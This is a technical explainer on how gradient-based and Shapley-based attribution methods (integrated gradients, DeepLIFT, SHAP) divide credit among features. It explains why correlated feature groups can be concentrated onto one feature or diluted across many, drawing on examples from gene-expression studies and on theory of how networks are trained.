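# Why gradient-based attribution credits a few features and overlooks correlated groups

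## How attribution methods divide a prediction among its features

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each part of that input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Engineers use these numbers to debug models, lenders use them to justify decisions, and scientists use them to find genes, brain regions or risk factors to study further.

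In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) trained two neural networks on gene expression data, which record how active each gene is in a tissue sample. One network predicted whether a person had Alzheimer's disease and the other predicted the stage of a breast tumour. On held-out data, their areas under the ROC curve were 0.959 and 0.932 respectively (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). SERPINA3 and UBTD2 were among the genes that stood out for Alzheimer's. Earlier work had linked SERPINA3 to prion diseases and UBTD2 to frontotemporal dementia.

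Data of this kind typically cover thousands of genes, but a chart of the results has room for only ten or twenty. Genes also tend to rise and fall together, so a gene on the chart often carries much the same information as others left off it. Whether a gene's absence from the chart means it doesn't matter depends on what the network learned to use, how the attribution rule divides credit, and what people take a ranking to mean. The rule is the easiest of these to specify because it is arithmetic.

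### Features, baselines and faithfulness

A feature is one input to a model, such as a gene's activity, a voxel (a small cube of a brain scan) or a column in a table. The running example in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) is a heart-disease table with 13 features, including age and type of chest pain, for each of 270 patients. An attribution is the amount of a prediction that an attribution method credits to one feature, and it can be negative.

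Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. Similarly, an attribution method compares the prediction with the model's output for a reference input, called the baseline. For images the baseline is often a black picture, and for patients it might be the average patient.

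The choice of comparison group matters a good deal. Chen, Lundberg and Lee used two groups to explain a network's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, age and sex received much of the credit. When he was compared with other older men, sex received none, age received less, and physical activity received much more.

An explanation is faithful when it matches what the model computes, even if the model is wrong about the world. If a network has learned something false about Alzheimer's disease, a faithful explanation will reproduce the error. A common test of faithfulness is ablation, which replaces the most credited features with baseline values and measures how much the output changes. A different kind of check is to look up a credited gene in the medical literature. A match suggests that the network and the attribution method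 together picked up something real, but it cannot show that the list of credited genes is complete.

### From the gradient to integrated gradients

Write f for the model, x for the input with features x₁ to x_d, x′ for the baseline and φᵢ for the attribution of feature i. The simplest quantity anyone can compute for a neural network is the gradient:

∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the slope of the output as feature i changes slightly and everything else stays put. Multiplying it by the feature's value gives gradient times input:

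φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the feature's contribution if the slope stays constant from xᵢ to zero, so zero is the implicit baseline. For any other baseline x′, the first factor becomes xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

Gradient and gradient times input can rank features in opposite orders. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the predicted capital comes from the first.

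When a function is not linear, its slope at one input can misstate how much a feature contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU (the rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises with x until x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

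Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope along the path by the distance travelled. In the tiny network, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, so x gets a credit of 1, which is the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to the full change, f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per prediction.

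### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced, gets a similar result in one backward pass through the network. It starts by running both the input and the reference through the network and recording, for every unit, the difference between the two activations. Call these differences Δ. DeepLIFT then splits the output's difference Δt into contributions C, one per feature, under a constraint called summation-to-delta:

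C₁ + C₂ + … + C_d = Δt

The device that carries credit backwards is the multiplier, a contribution divided by the difference that produced it:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

A multiplier is a slope over a finite step instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers chain together as slopes do: for a feature x that reaches the output t through hidden units y₁, y₂ and so on, m(x→t) is the sum over those units of m(x→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→t). For a layer that only adds up weighted inputs, the multiplier is the weight. For a bend such as a ReLU, the simplest option is the Rescale rule, which sets

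m = Δoutput / Δinput

In the tiny network above, the multipliers chain to ½ and the contribution is again 1.

Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is ordinary gradient computation, except that it replaces the slope at each nonlinearity with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. In their tests, its attributions were usually close to those of integrated gradients, except in networks that multiply signals together, as some recurrent networks do. In those networks, DeepLIFT can even violate its own rule that attributions sum to the change in the network's output. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that, because the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

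Shrikumar and colleagues also objected that Rescale can give no credit to an input that affects the output. For example, ReLU units can compute the smaller of two inputs as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If x₁ is 1, x₂ is 3 and the reference is zero for both, the output is 1. Rescale and integrated gradients both give all the credit to x₁, even though setting either input to zero would bring the output to zero.

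Their RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative parts of the difference arriving at a bend, Δx⁺ and Δx⁻. Writing g for the bend and x⁰ for its reference input, the positive part gets

Δy⁺ = ½[g(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − g(x⁰)] + ½[g(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − g(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

and the negative part gets the mirror image. The rule measures the effect of the positive push once on its own and once after the negative push, and takes the mean. For the smaller-of-two network it gives ½ to each input.

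Shrikumar and colleagues regard the all-or-nothing split as misleading, while Sundararajan and colleagues, discussing the same function, call the preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Both answers add up to 1, so both satisfy completeness, which gives no reason to prefer either. The difference is large for anyone reading a ranked list, because x₂ either ties for first place or gets no credit.

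The problem also occurred in a network that Shrikumar and colleagues trained on simulated DNA sequences. One of its tasks was to detect sequences containing two short patterns at once, and on that task gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale occasionally missed one of them. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

### Shapley values and the SHAP family

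The half-and-half answer has an older pedigree. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Applied to a model, the participants are features, and v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factorials look worse than they are. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives an equivalent recipe: add the features one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when feature i comes in, and average over all orders.

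A network cannot run on half an input, so someone has to decide what an absent feature looks like. The interventional Shapley value fills the gaps from a background set B of real cases:

v(S) = average over b in B of f(x_S, b_rest)

Interventional Shapley values keep the present features as they are, fill in the absent ones from a background case, and average the model's output over a set of background cases. This ignores correlations between features, so a hybrid case may combine one patient's weight with another patient's waist. Conditional Shapley values avoid such hybrids by filling in values that are likely given the present features, but they divide credit quite differently. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) prefer the term "marginal Shapley values" for the interventional kind.

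Computing Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of features, and d features have 2^d such sets. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this is generally infeasible above about 20 features. Researchers have therefore developed many approximations. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named this use of Shapley values SHAP and proposed several methods of estimating them. Chen, Covert and colleagues later counted 24 algorithms for Shapley-based explanation.

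SHAP is a family of methods, only some of which use gradients. Kernel SHAP runs the model on many partly masked inputs and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. It works on any model and doesn't compute gradients. TreeSHAP uses the branching structure of decision trees. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP are built for neural networks. If a paper reports "SHAP values" without further detail, they might come from any of these methods.

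DeepSHAP, in its current form, runs DeepLIFT once against each case in the background set and averages the results:

φᵢ = average over b in B of Cᵢ(x, b)

Lundberg and Lee's original version used a single reference, the average input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee showed why many references are better. The interventional Shapley value equals the average of the Shapley values computed against each background case separately, and for a nonlinear model, this average differs from the value computed against the average case. When they explained an image classifier against an all-black reference, black pixels got little credit even where they formed part of the object, because those pixels matched the reference. Averaging over 1,000 random training images removed most of this bias.

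DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline, but the smaller-of-two network, which has only such layers, is a counterexample. The Rescale rule gives its two inputs 1 and 0, while their Shapley values are both ½.

GradientSHAP does for integrated gradients what DeepSHAP does for DeepLIFT. The idea comes from *expected gradients*, a method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019):

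φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b))]

GradientSHAP draws a random background case and a point chosen uniformly on the line between it and the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the background case, then averages the results over many draws. As the number of draws grows, the average approaches integrated gradients averaged over the background set. Despite the method's name, the average need not approach the Shapley value. With zero as the only reference, the two inputs of the network that outputs the smaller of them again receive attributions of 1 and 0.

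### Where the rules agree

All these differences vanish for a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + c. With a single baseline, every rule gives

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

In a linear model, the gradient for feature i is its weight wᵢ everywhere, so gradient times (input minus baseline) gives the feature a credit of wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrated gradients gives the same credit because it averages this constant gradient along a line from the baseline to the input. DeepLIFT does too, because its multiplier for a weighted sum is the weight. Ancona and colleagues proved that the gradient methods and DeepLIFT agree in this case. The Shapley value is also the same, because adding feature i changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) whichever features are already present, so averaging over orders leaves that amount unchanged. If a background set is used instead of a single baseline, x′ᵢ becomes the feature's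 average over that set, a result Lundberg and Lee call Linear SHAP.

In the example of the two investments, suppose that the amounts people put into each are unrelated, and that the baseline is an investor with $90,000 in the first and $500 in the second, whose predicted capital is $99,500. The first investment's credit is 1.05 × 10,000 = $10,500 and the second's is 10 × 500 = $5,000. These add up to $15,500, the difference between the $115,000 prediction and the baseline's $99,500. Replacing the baseline amounts with the actual ones changes the prediction by the same two amounts in either order.

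Because these rules agree on a linear model when they use the same baseline, switching between them will not move credit that lands on one of several similar features. The cause must be the weights, which come from training, or how far each feature is from the baseline.

### From single cases to a top-ten list

Everything so far concerns one prediction. To say which genes matter to a network overall, the usual step is to compute attributions for n cases and take the mean absolute value for each feature:

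Iᵢ = (1/n) × (|φᵢ(case 1)| + … + |φᵢ(case n)|)

Without the absolute values, attributions from cases above and below the baseline would cancel. In a linear model with the average case as baseline, every feature's signed attributions average to exactly zero over the data. Taking absolute values makes the score Iᵢ equal to |wᵢ| times the feature's average distance from the baseline. Sorting the features by Iᵢ gives a global ranking, and figures show the top k features, with k usually chosen to fit the space.

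Rankings within a single case are less reliable. Koenen and Wright (2024) point out in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that an important feature gets almost no credit in any case where its value is near its baseline. They simulated data with 20 features, 10 of which affected the outcome, and took the ten largest absolute attributions in each case. Methods that average over many baselines picked out the right features more reliably than methods that use one. Plain gradients did almost perfectly when effects were linear, because the slope of a linear effect does not shrink at the baseline. However, the simulated features were uncorrelated, so the results are little evidence of how correlated features would be ranked.

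### Two kinds of redundancy

Features can be redundant in two ways that are easy to confuse. They are redundant in the data when some of them suffice to predict another. For example, two genes that rise and fall together across patients are redundant in this sense, whichever network is trained on the data. Features are redundant in the function when the model uses several of them, any one of which would be enough to produce the same output.

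Features can be redundant in the data without being redundant in the function the network computes, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a network may put all its weight on one of two correlated genes and none on the other. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the reverse case, a small network whose output stops rising once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, either alone would produce the same output, even if the two are statistically independent.

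The attribution rules above are computed from the model's function, and their formulas have no term for the correlation between a present feature and an absent one. In a linear model, a gene with zero weight gets zero credit, even if it is closely correlated with a gene that has a large weight. The zero credit accurately describes the model, but it isn't evidence that the gene is irrelevant to the disease.

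A correlated group is a set of features that rise and fall together in the data and so carry overlapping information. Attribution can misrepresent such a group through concentration or dilution. In concentration, one member gets most of the group's credit, as when one gene in a group of ten gets 9 of 10 units and the other nine share the remaining unit. In dilution, the credit is split among the members so that each ranks low. For example, ten genes with 1 unit each all rank below an unrelated gene with 2. A top-ten list still includes a member of the group under concentration, but under dilution it can omit the group entirely, even if the group has the largest influence on the prediction.

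## Why a trained network may rely on only some of its correlated features

Suppose two features are exact copies of each other, x₁ = x₂ = z, and the target (the quantity to predict) is z. The models x₁, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 2x₁ − x₂ all output z, so they predict equally well. But at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of 0, their attributions are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1). x₂ has no effect on the first model's output, the same effect as x₁ on the second's, and a negative effect on the third's.

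All of these attributions are faithful. If the instrument that measures x₂ broke and read 0 for everyone, the models would output z, z/2 and 2z, as the attributions imply. The models' outputs differ only when x₁ and x₂ differ, which never happens in the data. More data of the same kind wouldn't determine how to divide credit between the two features, because any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Which model training produces from the Rashomon set (all the models that predict about equally well) depends on the starting weights, the update rule and any penalty on large weights.

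### Gradient descent on a linear model

Gradient descent starts from initial weights, usually small random numbers, and repeatedly changes every weight by a small step that reduces the loss, a measure of the model's error. For a linear model with squared error, the step for weight wᵢ is

Δwᵢ = −η × average of [(prediction − target) × xᵢ]

where η is the learning rate. If x₁ and x₂ are copies, this formula gives both weights the same step every time. Their sum moves to 1, while their difference stays wherever it started. Starting weights of 0.02 and 0.01 end at 0.505 and 0.495. With ten copies and a start near zero, each weight ends near 0.1, which is the dilution described earlier.

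A feature's units affect its credit because the step is proportional to xᵢ. If a change of units doubles the values of x₂, its weight grows twice as fast as x₁'s, and training from zero ends at weights of 0.2 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂. When z is 1, x₂ equals 2, so it gets 0.8 of the credit and x₁ gets 0.2. Standardising the features (rescaling each to mean 0 and variance 1) removes this effect.

Real features are rarely exact copies. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, gradient descent learns the sum of the weights at a rate proportional to 1 + ρ and their difference at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ. The difference is therefore slower by a factor of

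(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

which is 19 at a correlation of 0.9 and 199 at 0.99. Say the target is exactly x₁, so that the right weights are 1 and 0, and training starts from zero at a correlation of 0.9. By the time the sum has covered 99% of its distance, the difference has covered only 22%, and the weights are about 0.60 and 0.39. This model already explains 97% of the target's variance. Anyone who stopped training there would have a good predictor that gives x₂ almost 40% of the credit, although the target doesn't depend on x₂ at all. Training for longer would eventually correct this.

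### When weights multiply

So far, gradient descent has spread credit across correlated features, if anything too widely. This changes in networks where each feature's influence is a product of weights. The simplest is a diagonal linear network, in which every input has its own hidden unit, with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, so the feature's effective weight is w = u × v. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) shows that if u and v start out equal in size, they remain so, which makes w = u² (up to sign).

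By the chain rule, the step for u now contains a factor of u itself, so larger weights grow faster. With two copied features, both values of u grow by the same percentage at each step and their ratio never changes. If they start at 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio is 2 to 1, the effective weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, and training ends at 0.8 and 0.2. A linear model with the same two starting numbers ended almost even. The head start is an accident of the random initial weights, so another run could just as well give 0.8 to x₂. (Boosted trees, which add one small tree at a time, have a related head-start effect called first-mover bias.)

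Woodworth and colleagues worked out where such a network ends up when there are more features than cases and many sets of weights fit the data exactly. To allow negative weights, they gave each feature two units, so that wᵢ is the difference of two squares, and started every unit at the same value α. They proved that if gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the perfect fit with the smallest value of

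Q(w) = α² × Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(s) = 2 − √(4 + s²) + s × arcsinh(s/2)

For large α, Q behaves like the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the weight is spread across many features. As α shrinks towards zero, Q behaves like the sum of the absolute weights, which favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. Changing the scale of the starting values is enough to move the network from one kind of solution to the other.

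The sparse limit is hard to reach, however. Woodworth and colleagues' guarantee for it requires an exponentially small α, while a moderately large α is enough for the sharing limit. Suppose x₂ is a slightly weaker copy, x₂ = 0.9z. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights then puts a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂, because using x₂ alone would take a weight of 1.11. If both values of u start at 0.01, the squared-weight network ends with effective weights of 0.73 on x₁ and 0.30 on x₂. If they start at one millionth, it ends with 0.95 and 0.06. The linear model trained from zero ends with 0.55 and 0.50.

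When two features are exact copies, the result doesn't predict that the network will rely on only one of them, because the weights (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) all have the same sum of absolute values. Equal starting values lead to an equal split. The 0.8 and 0.2 above came from unequal starting values.

Two papers remove some of the other idealisations. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend the analysis to any number of layers and to gradient descent with realistic step sizes, and relate the solution to a weighted sum of absolute values. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves a similar result, with a modified version of the sum, for infinitesimally small starting values. Both papers still cover only diagonal networks, which almost nobody uses on real data.

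In a fully connected network, each unit in the first hidden layer receives every input. If two inputs are exact copies, each unit's weights for them receive identical updates, regardless of the later layers or the network's nonlinearity. The difference between those weights therefore stays at its random starting value, as in the linear model. If the starting weights are small, the network will rely about equally on the two copies, unlike the diagonal network with its 4-to-1 split.

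Theorems showing that networks learn "simple" solutions do not necessarily imply that those solutions use few features. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers one explanation of why fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks learn simple solutions first, where "simple" means expressible with few hidden units, convolutional kernels or attention heads. A single hidden unit can take ten correlated genes as input, so a network can be very simple in this sense and still use the whole group.

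### Penalties and dropout

Developers often add a penalty on the weights to the loss. The L1 penalty, used in the regression method called the lasso, is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The L2 penalty, used in ridge regression, is proportional to the sum of their squares. For the three models at the start, the sums are:

| Model | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Sum of squared weights (L2) |
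|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 3 | 5 |

Both penalties rule out the third model. Of the other two, the even split has the smaller L2 penalty, but their L1 penalties are equal. With real data, a small difference in how well each feature happens to fit the sample usually breaks the tie, and the lasso then tends to keep one feature and set the others' weights to zero. *Dual Lasso Selector* (2017) describes the choice within a highly correlated group as random, and notes that genes in the same biological pathway tend to form such groups. The lasso could therefore select a different gene in a new sample of patients.

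Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed adding the two penalties together so that strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model as a group. The combined penalty gives identical features identical weights. Zou and Hastie also bounded the difference between two features' weights in terms of the features' correlation, according to *A Component Lasso* (2013). The elastic net is also useful for gene data because it can select more features than there are cases, which the lasso cannot do, according to *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008). With 200 patients and 10,000 genes, the lasso can select at most 200 genes, even if more are relevant.

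In neural networks, the L2 penalty is usually called weight decay, and it doesn't always spread weight across correlated features. If a feature's effective weight is a product w = u × v, the smallest possible value of ½(u² + v²) is |w|, so an L2 penalty on the factors amounts to an L1 penalty on the product. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) uses this deliberately to make networks sparse, and extends it to more factors. With three factors, the penalty is proportional to |w| to the power ⅔. Summed over two identical features, that is 1 for the weights (1, 0) and 1.26 for (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty is lower when the network uses only one of them.

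For ordinary ReLU networks, *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that weight decay is equivalent to penalising each hidden unit by the length of its input weight vector times the length of its output weight vector. This favours networks with few active units. But the length of a unit's input weight vector is the square root of a sum of squares, so the penalty is still smallest when the weight is spread over duplicate inputs. Weight decay can therefore produce a network with few active hidden units, each of which spreads its weight across duplicate inputs.

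Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Applied to the inputs of a linear model, it works much like an L2 penalty. If dropout deletes each feature with probability p and scales up the survivors by 1/(1 − p), the expected squared error grows by

p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ² × average of xᵢ²

With standardised features and p = ½, the added penalties for the three models above are 1, 0.5 and 5, respectively. The even split has the smallest penalty because when one copy is dropped, the other still contributes to the prediction.

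Most networks apply dropout to hidden units rather than inputs, and there is less evidence about how this affects reliance on inputs. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022), networks that learned logic gates had more redundancy in their hidden layers when trained with dropout. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, derived equations for two-layer networks in which dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden units. Neither result settles whether dropout spreads reliance over correlated inputs, since ten redundant hidden units can all depend on the same gene.

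### Gradient starvation

If ordinary networks share credit between duplicates, concentration has to come mainly from differences between features, such as their strength. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation*.

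The mechanism depends on the loss. Networks that sort cases into two classes usually train on cross-entropy, which for a label y of +1 or −1 and an output f is log(1 + e^(−yf)). Call yf the margin, m. It is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. In the gradient, each case counts with a factor of

1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start of training every margin is near 0, so each case's gradient is scaled by a factor of about ½. The weights for the strongest feature grow fastest and raise the margins of all the cases in which that feature gives the right answer. Once a case has a margin of 5, little error is left to correct, and its factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller than at the start. The factor is the same for all features, so the weights for a second feature that is informative about the same cases now barely grow, even though that feature still predicts the target.

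Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, under restrictive conditions, strengthening the stronger of two features reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a task with two classes, two features that overlap in a specific way, and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. Its "features" are directions in the network's internal representation, which need not correspond to single inputs. The theorem does not show that the response to the weaker feature falls to zero.

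Their experiment with coloured digits goes beyond these conditions. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 in images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. A quarter of the labels were wrong, which limited any classifier based on shape to 75% accuracy. An ordinary network reached 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% in the test. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0% in the test, so the shapes were learnable.

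A rule based on colour alone would have scored 10% in the test. The ordinary network therefore made some use of shape, but it usually followed colour when the two conflicted. Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's output, which keeps margins small so that cases continue to contribute to the gradient. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. Both networks scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, so the network trained with the new penalty still used colour, but it relied more on shape than the ordinary network did. They tuned the settings on the test environment, as is usual for this benchmark, so 68.4% is optimistic for anyone who doesn't know in advance which feature will fail.

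### Simplicity bias

Some features also require the network to learn a more complicated function than others do. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this by the number of straight pieces in the best decision boundary. For a "linear" feature, one cut separates the positive cases from the negative ones. For a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along the axis, so a classifier needs four cuts.

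In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on one linear feature and 249 five-slab features, each of which could predict the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features the network used, they shuffled feature values across cases, which breaks their link to the label. When they shuffled the linear feature, the area under the precision-recall curve fell to 0.5, no better than guessing. When they shuffled all 249 others at once, it stayed at 1.0. Networks trained on the same kind of data without the linear feature learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so neither network size nor sample size had prevented the first network from learning them.

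Networks still preferred the simple feature when it was a worse predictor. In one variant, the linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other features, now with seven bands, allowed 100%. Networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data. Shah and colleagues found that L2 penalties and dropout did not remove the bias in their experiments. They also proved a version of the result, but only for a network with one hidden layer and a dataset with one linear feature, one three-band feature and noise.

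In this extreme case of concentration, a faithful attribution method would give no credit to 249 perfectly predictive features. The result's relevance to genes is less clear, because the slabs and the linear feature are related only through the label and differ greatly in complexity. Two genes that rise and fall together usually relate to a disease in much the same way, so a preference for simple features is unlikely to make a network use one and drop the other. Simplicity bias better explains why a network might use a single marker gene and miss a combination of genes that predicts equally well.

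### Optimizers and the amount of data

Shah and colleagues saw the same bias with several optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), but later work found that the choice of optimizer matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of cases, with Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This rescaling affects starvation because a weight with a small but consistent gradient can still take a full-sized step.

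Their main test used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photo of a car or truck in the bottom half. The digit matched the label 95% of the time, and the photo always did. They divided the test images into four groups by the combination of digit and vehicle, and measured accuracy on the worst group. It was 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam, so Adam reduced the network's reliance on the digit, but the network still relied on it heavily.

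However, when Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, the figures rose to 71.04% and 84.66%. The hidden layers had learned a good deal about the vehicles, but the original output hardly used it. An attribution computed for that output would give the photo little credit, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network had learned nothing about it. Their theory, like most in this area, covers two-layer ReLU networks on simple synthetic data.

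Learning more features at once isn't always an improvement. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the size of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. In their account, SGD learns features one by one, strongest first, while Muon learns them together. They added to each MNIST digit a single lit pixel whose position encoded the digit's label. The SGD-trained network relied more on the digit's shape, and the Muon-trained network relied more on the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter, the advantage shifted from SGD to Muon. The same data can therefore yield different attributions depending on the optimizer, and the direction of the difference depends on which feature is stronger.

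*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that suppression also occurs in a two-layer ReLU network that is nonlinear throughout training. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, but a third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in almost all cases. SGD learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, which then suppresses learning of the true rule, even with enough data to learn that rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires the share of cases where the shortcut disagrees with the label to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger share, the network eventually learned both, with some hidden units responding to the shortcut and others to the true rule.

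Other recent results suggest that reliance on a few easy features is common but not permanent. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that image networks used a few coarse, low-frequency components of pictures even though many fine-grained components together predicted better. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) got networks to use the neglected photo half of the digit-and-vehicle images by removing the top-ranked directions from their weights. However, related methods for diversifying language models did no better than training several models from different random starts.

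Which features a network relies on also depends on sample size. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a description of the model and the length of a description of the data given the model. A complex feature adds a fixed amount to the model's description, so using it shortens the total only if it improves predictions on enough cases. In the paper's partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grew, as this account predicts. If the same holds for gene expression, a network trained on a few hundred patients may use fewer kinds of evidence than one trained on many thousands, even if the biology is identical.

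## How attribution rules treat redundant features that the network uses

A trained network can rely on several features that carry the same information. The credit each feature gets then depends on the attribution rule. To isolate the rule's effect, each example below compares different rules on a single function. The baseline is zero for every feature, so removing a feature means setting it to 0.

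### When either feature is enough

Take the small network that Shrikumar and colleagues describe, whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

At the input (1, 1), either feature alone would keep the output at 1, so removing one feature at a time gives each a credit of 0. The gradient is also (0, 0), because the features sum to 2 and a small change to either leaves the sum above 1. Yet setting both features to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

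This is called saturation, because the function has reached a limit beyond which more input has no effect. DeepLIFT's comparison with a reference was meant for such cases. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the method, also mentions recurrent networks, whose memory units often use functions that flatten out at both ends.

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give (0.5, 0.5) here, by different routes.

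Integrated gradients moves both features from 0 to 1 together, so their sum is 2α at a fraction α of the way along the path. The slope for each feature is 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, which averages to 0.5. Each feature changes by 1, so its credit is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

To apply DeepLIFT, we can write the function as a network with z = 1 − x₁ − x₂, h = ReLU(z) and f = 1 − h. Between the baseline and the input, z falls from 1 to −1 and h falls from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier for the ReLU is −1/−2 = ½. The weight from x₁ to z is −1 and the weight from h to f is −1, so the multiplier from x₁ to f is (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½.

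Shapley values average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. With two redundant features, the one added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets ½.

The agreement depends on the two inputs being equal. At (1, 3), the sum along the path is 4α, so the slope is 1 for only the first quarter. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give credits of 0.25 and 0.75. The Shapley values are still 0.5 each, because either feature alone is enough to reach the limit. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide the credit in proportion to the size of each input, even though the excess has no effect on the output.

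### Why one number per feature is not enough

In the saturated example, removing either feature alone changes the output by 0, and removing both changes it by 1. Two scores that are both 0 cannot add up to 1, so any attribution must be wrong about either the effect of removing one feature or the effect of removing both.

Ancona and colleagues generalised this with a property they call sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if the attributions of any n features add up to the change in output when all n are removed. Removing one feature at a time satisfies it for n = 1 by construction, and integrated gradients satisfies it when n is the total number of features. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied, including DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, satisfy it for every n only if the model is linear or behaves as if it were.

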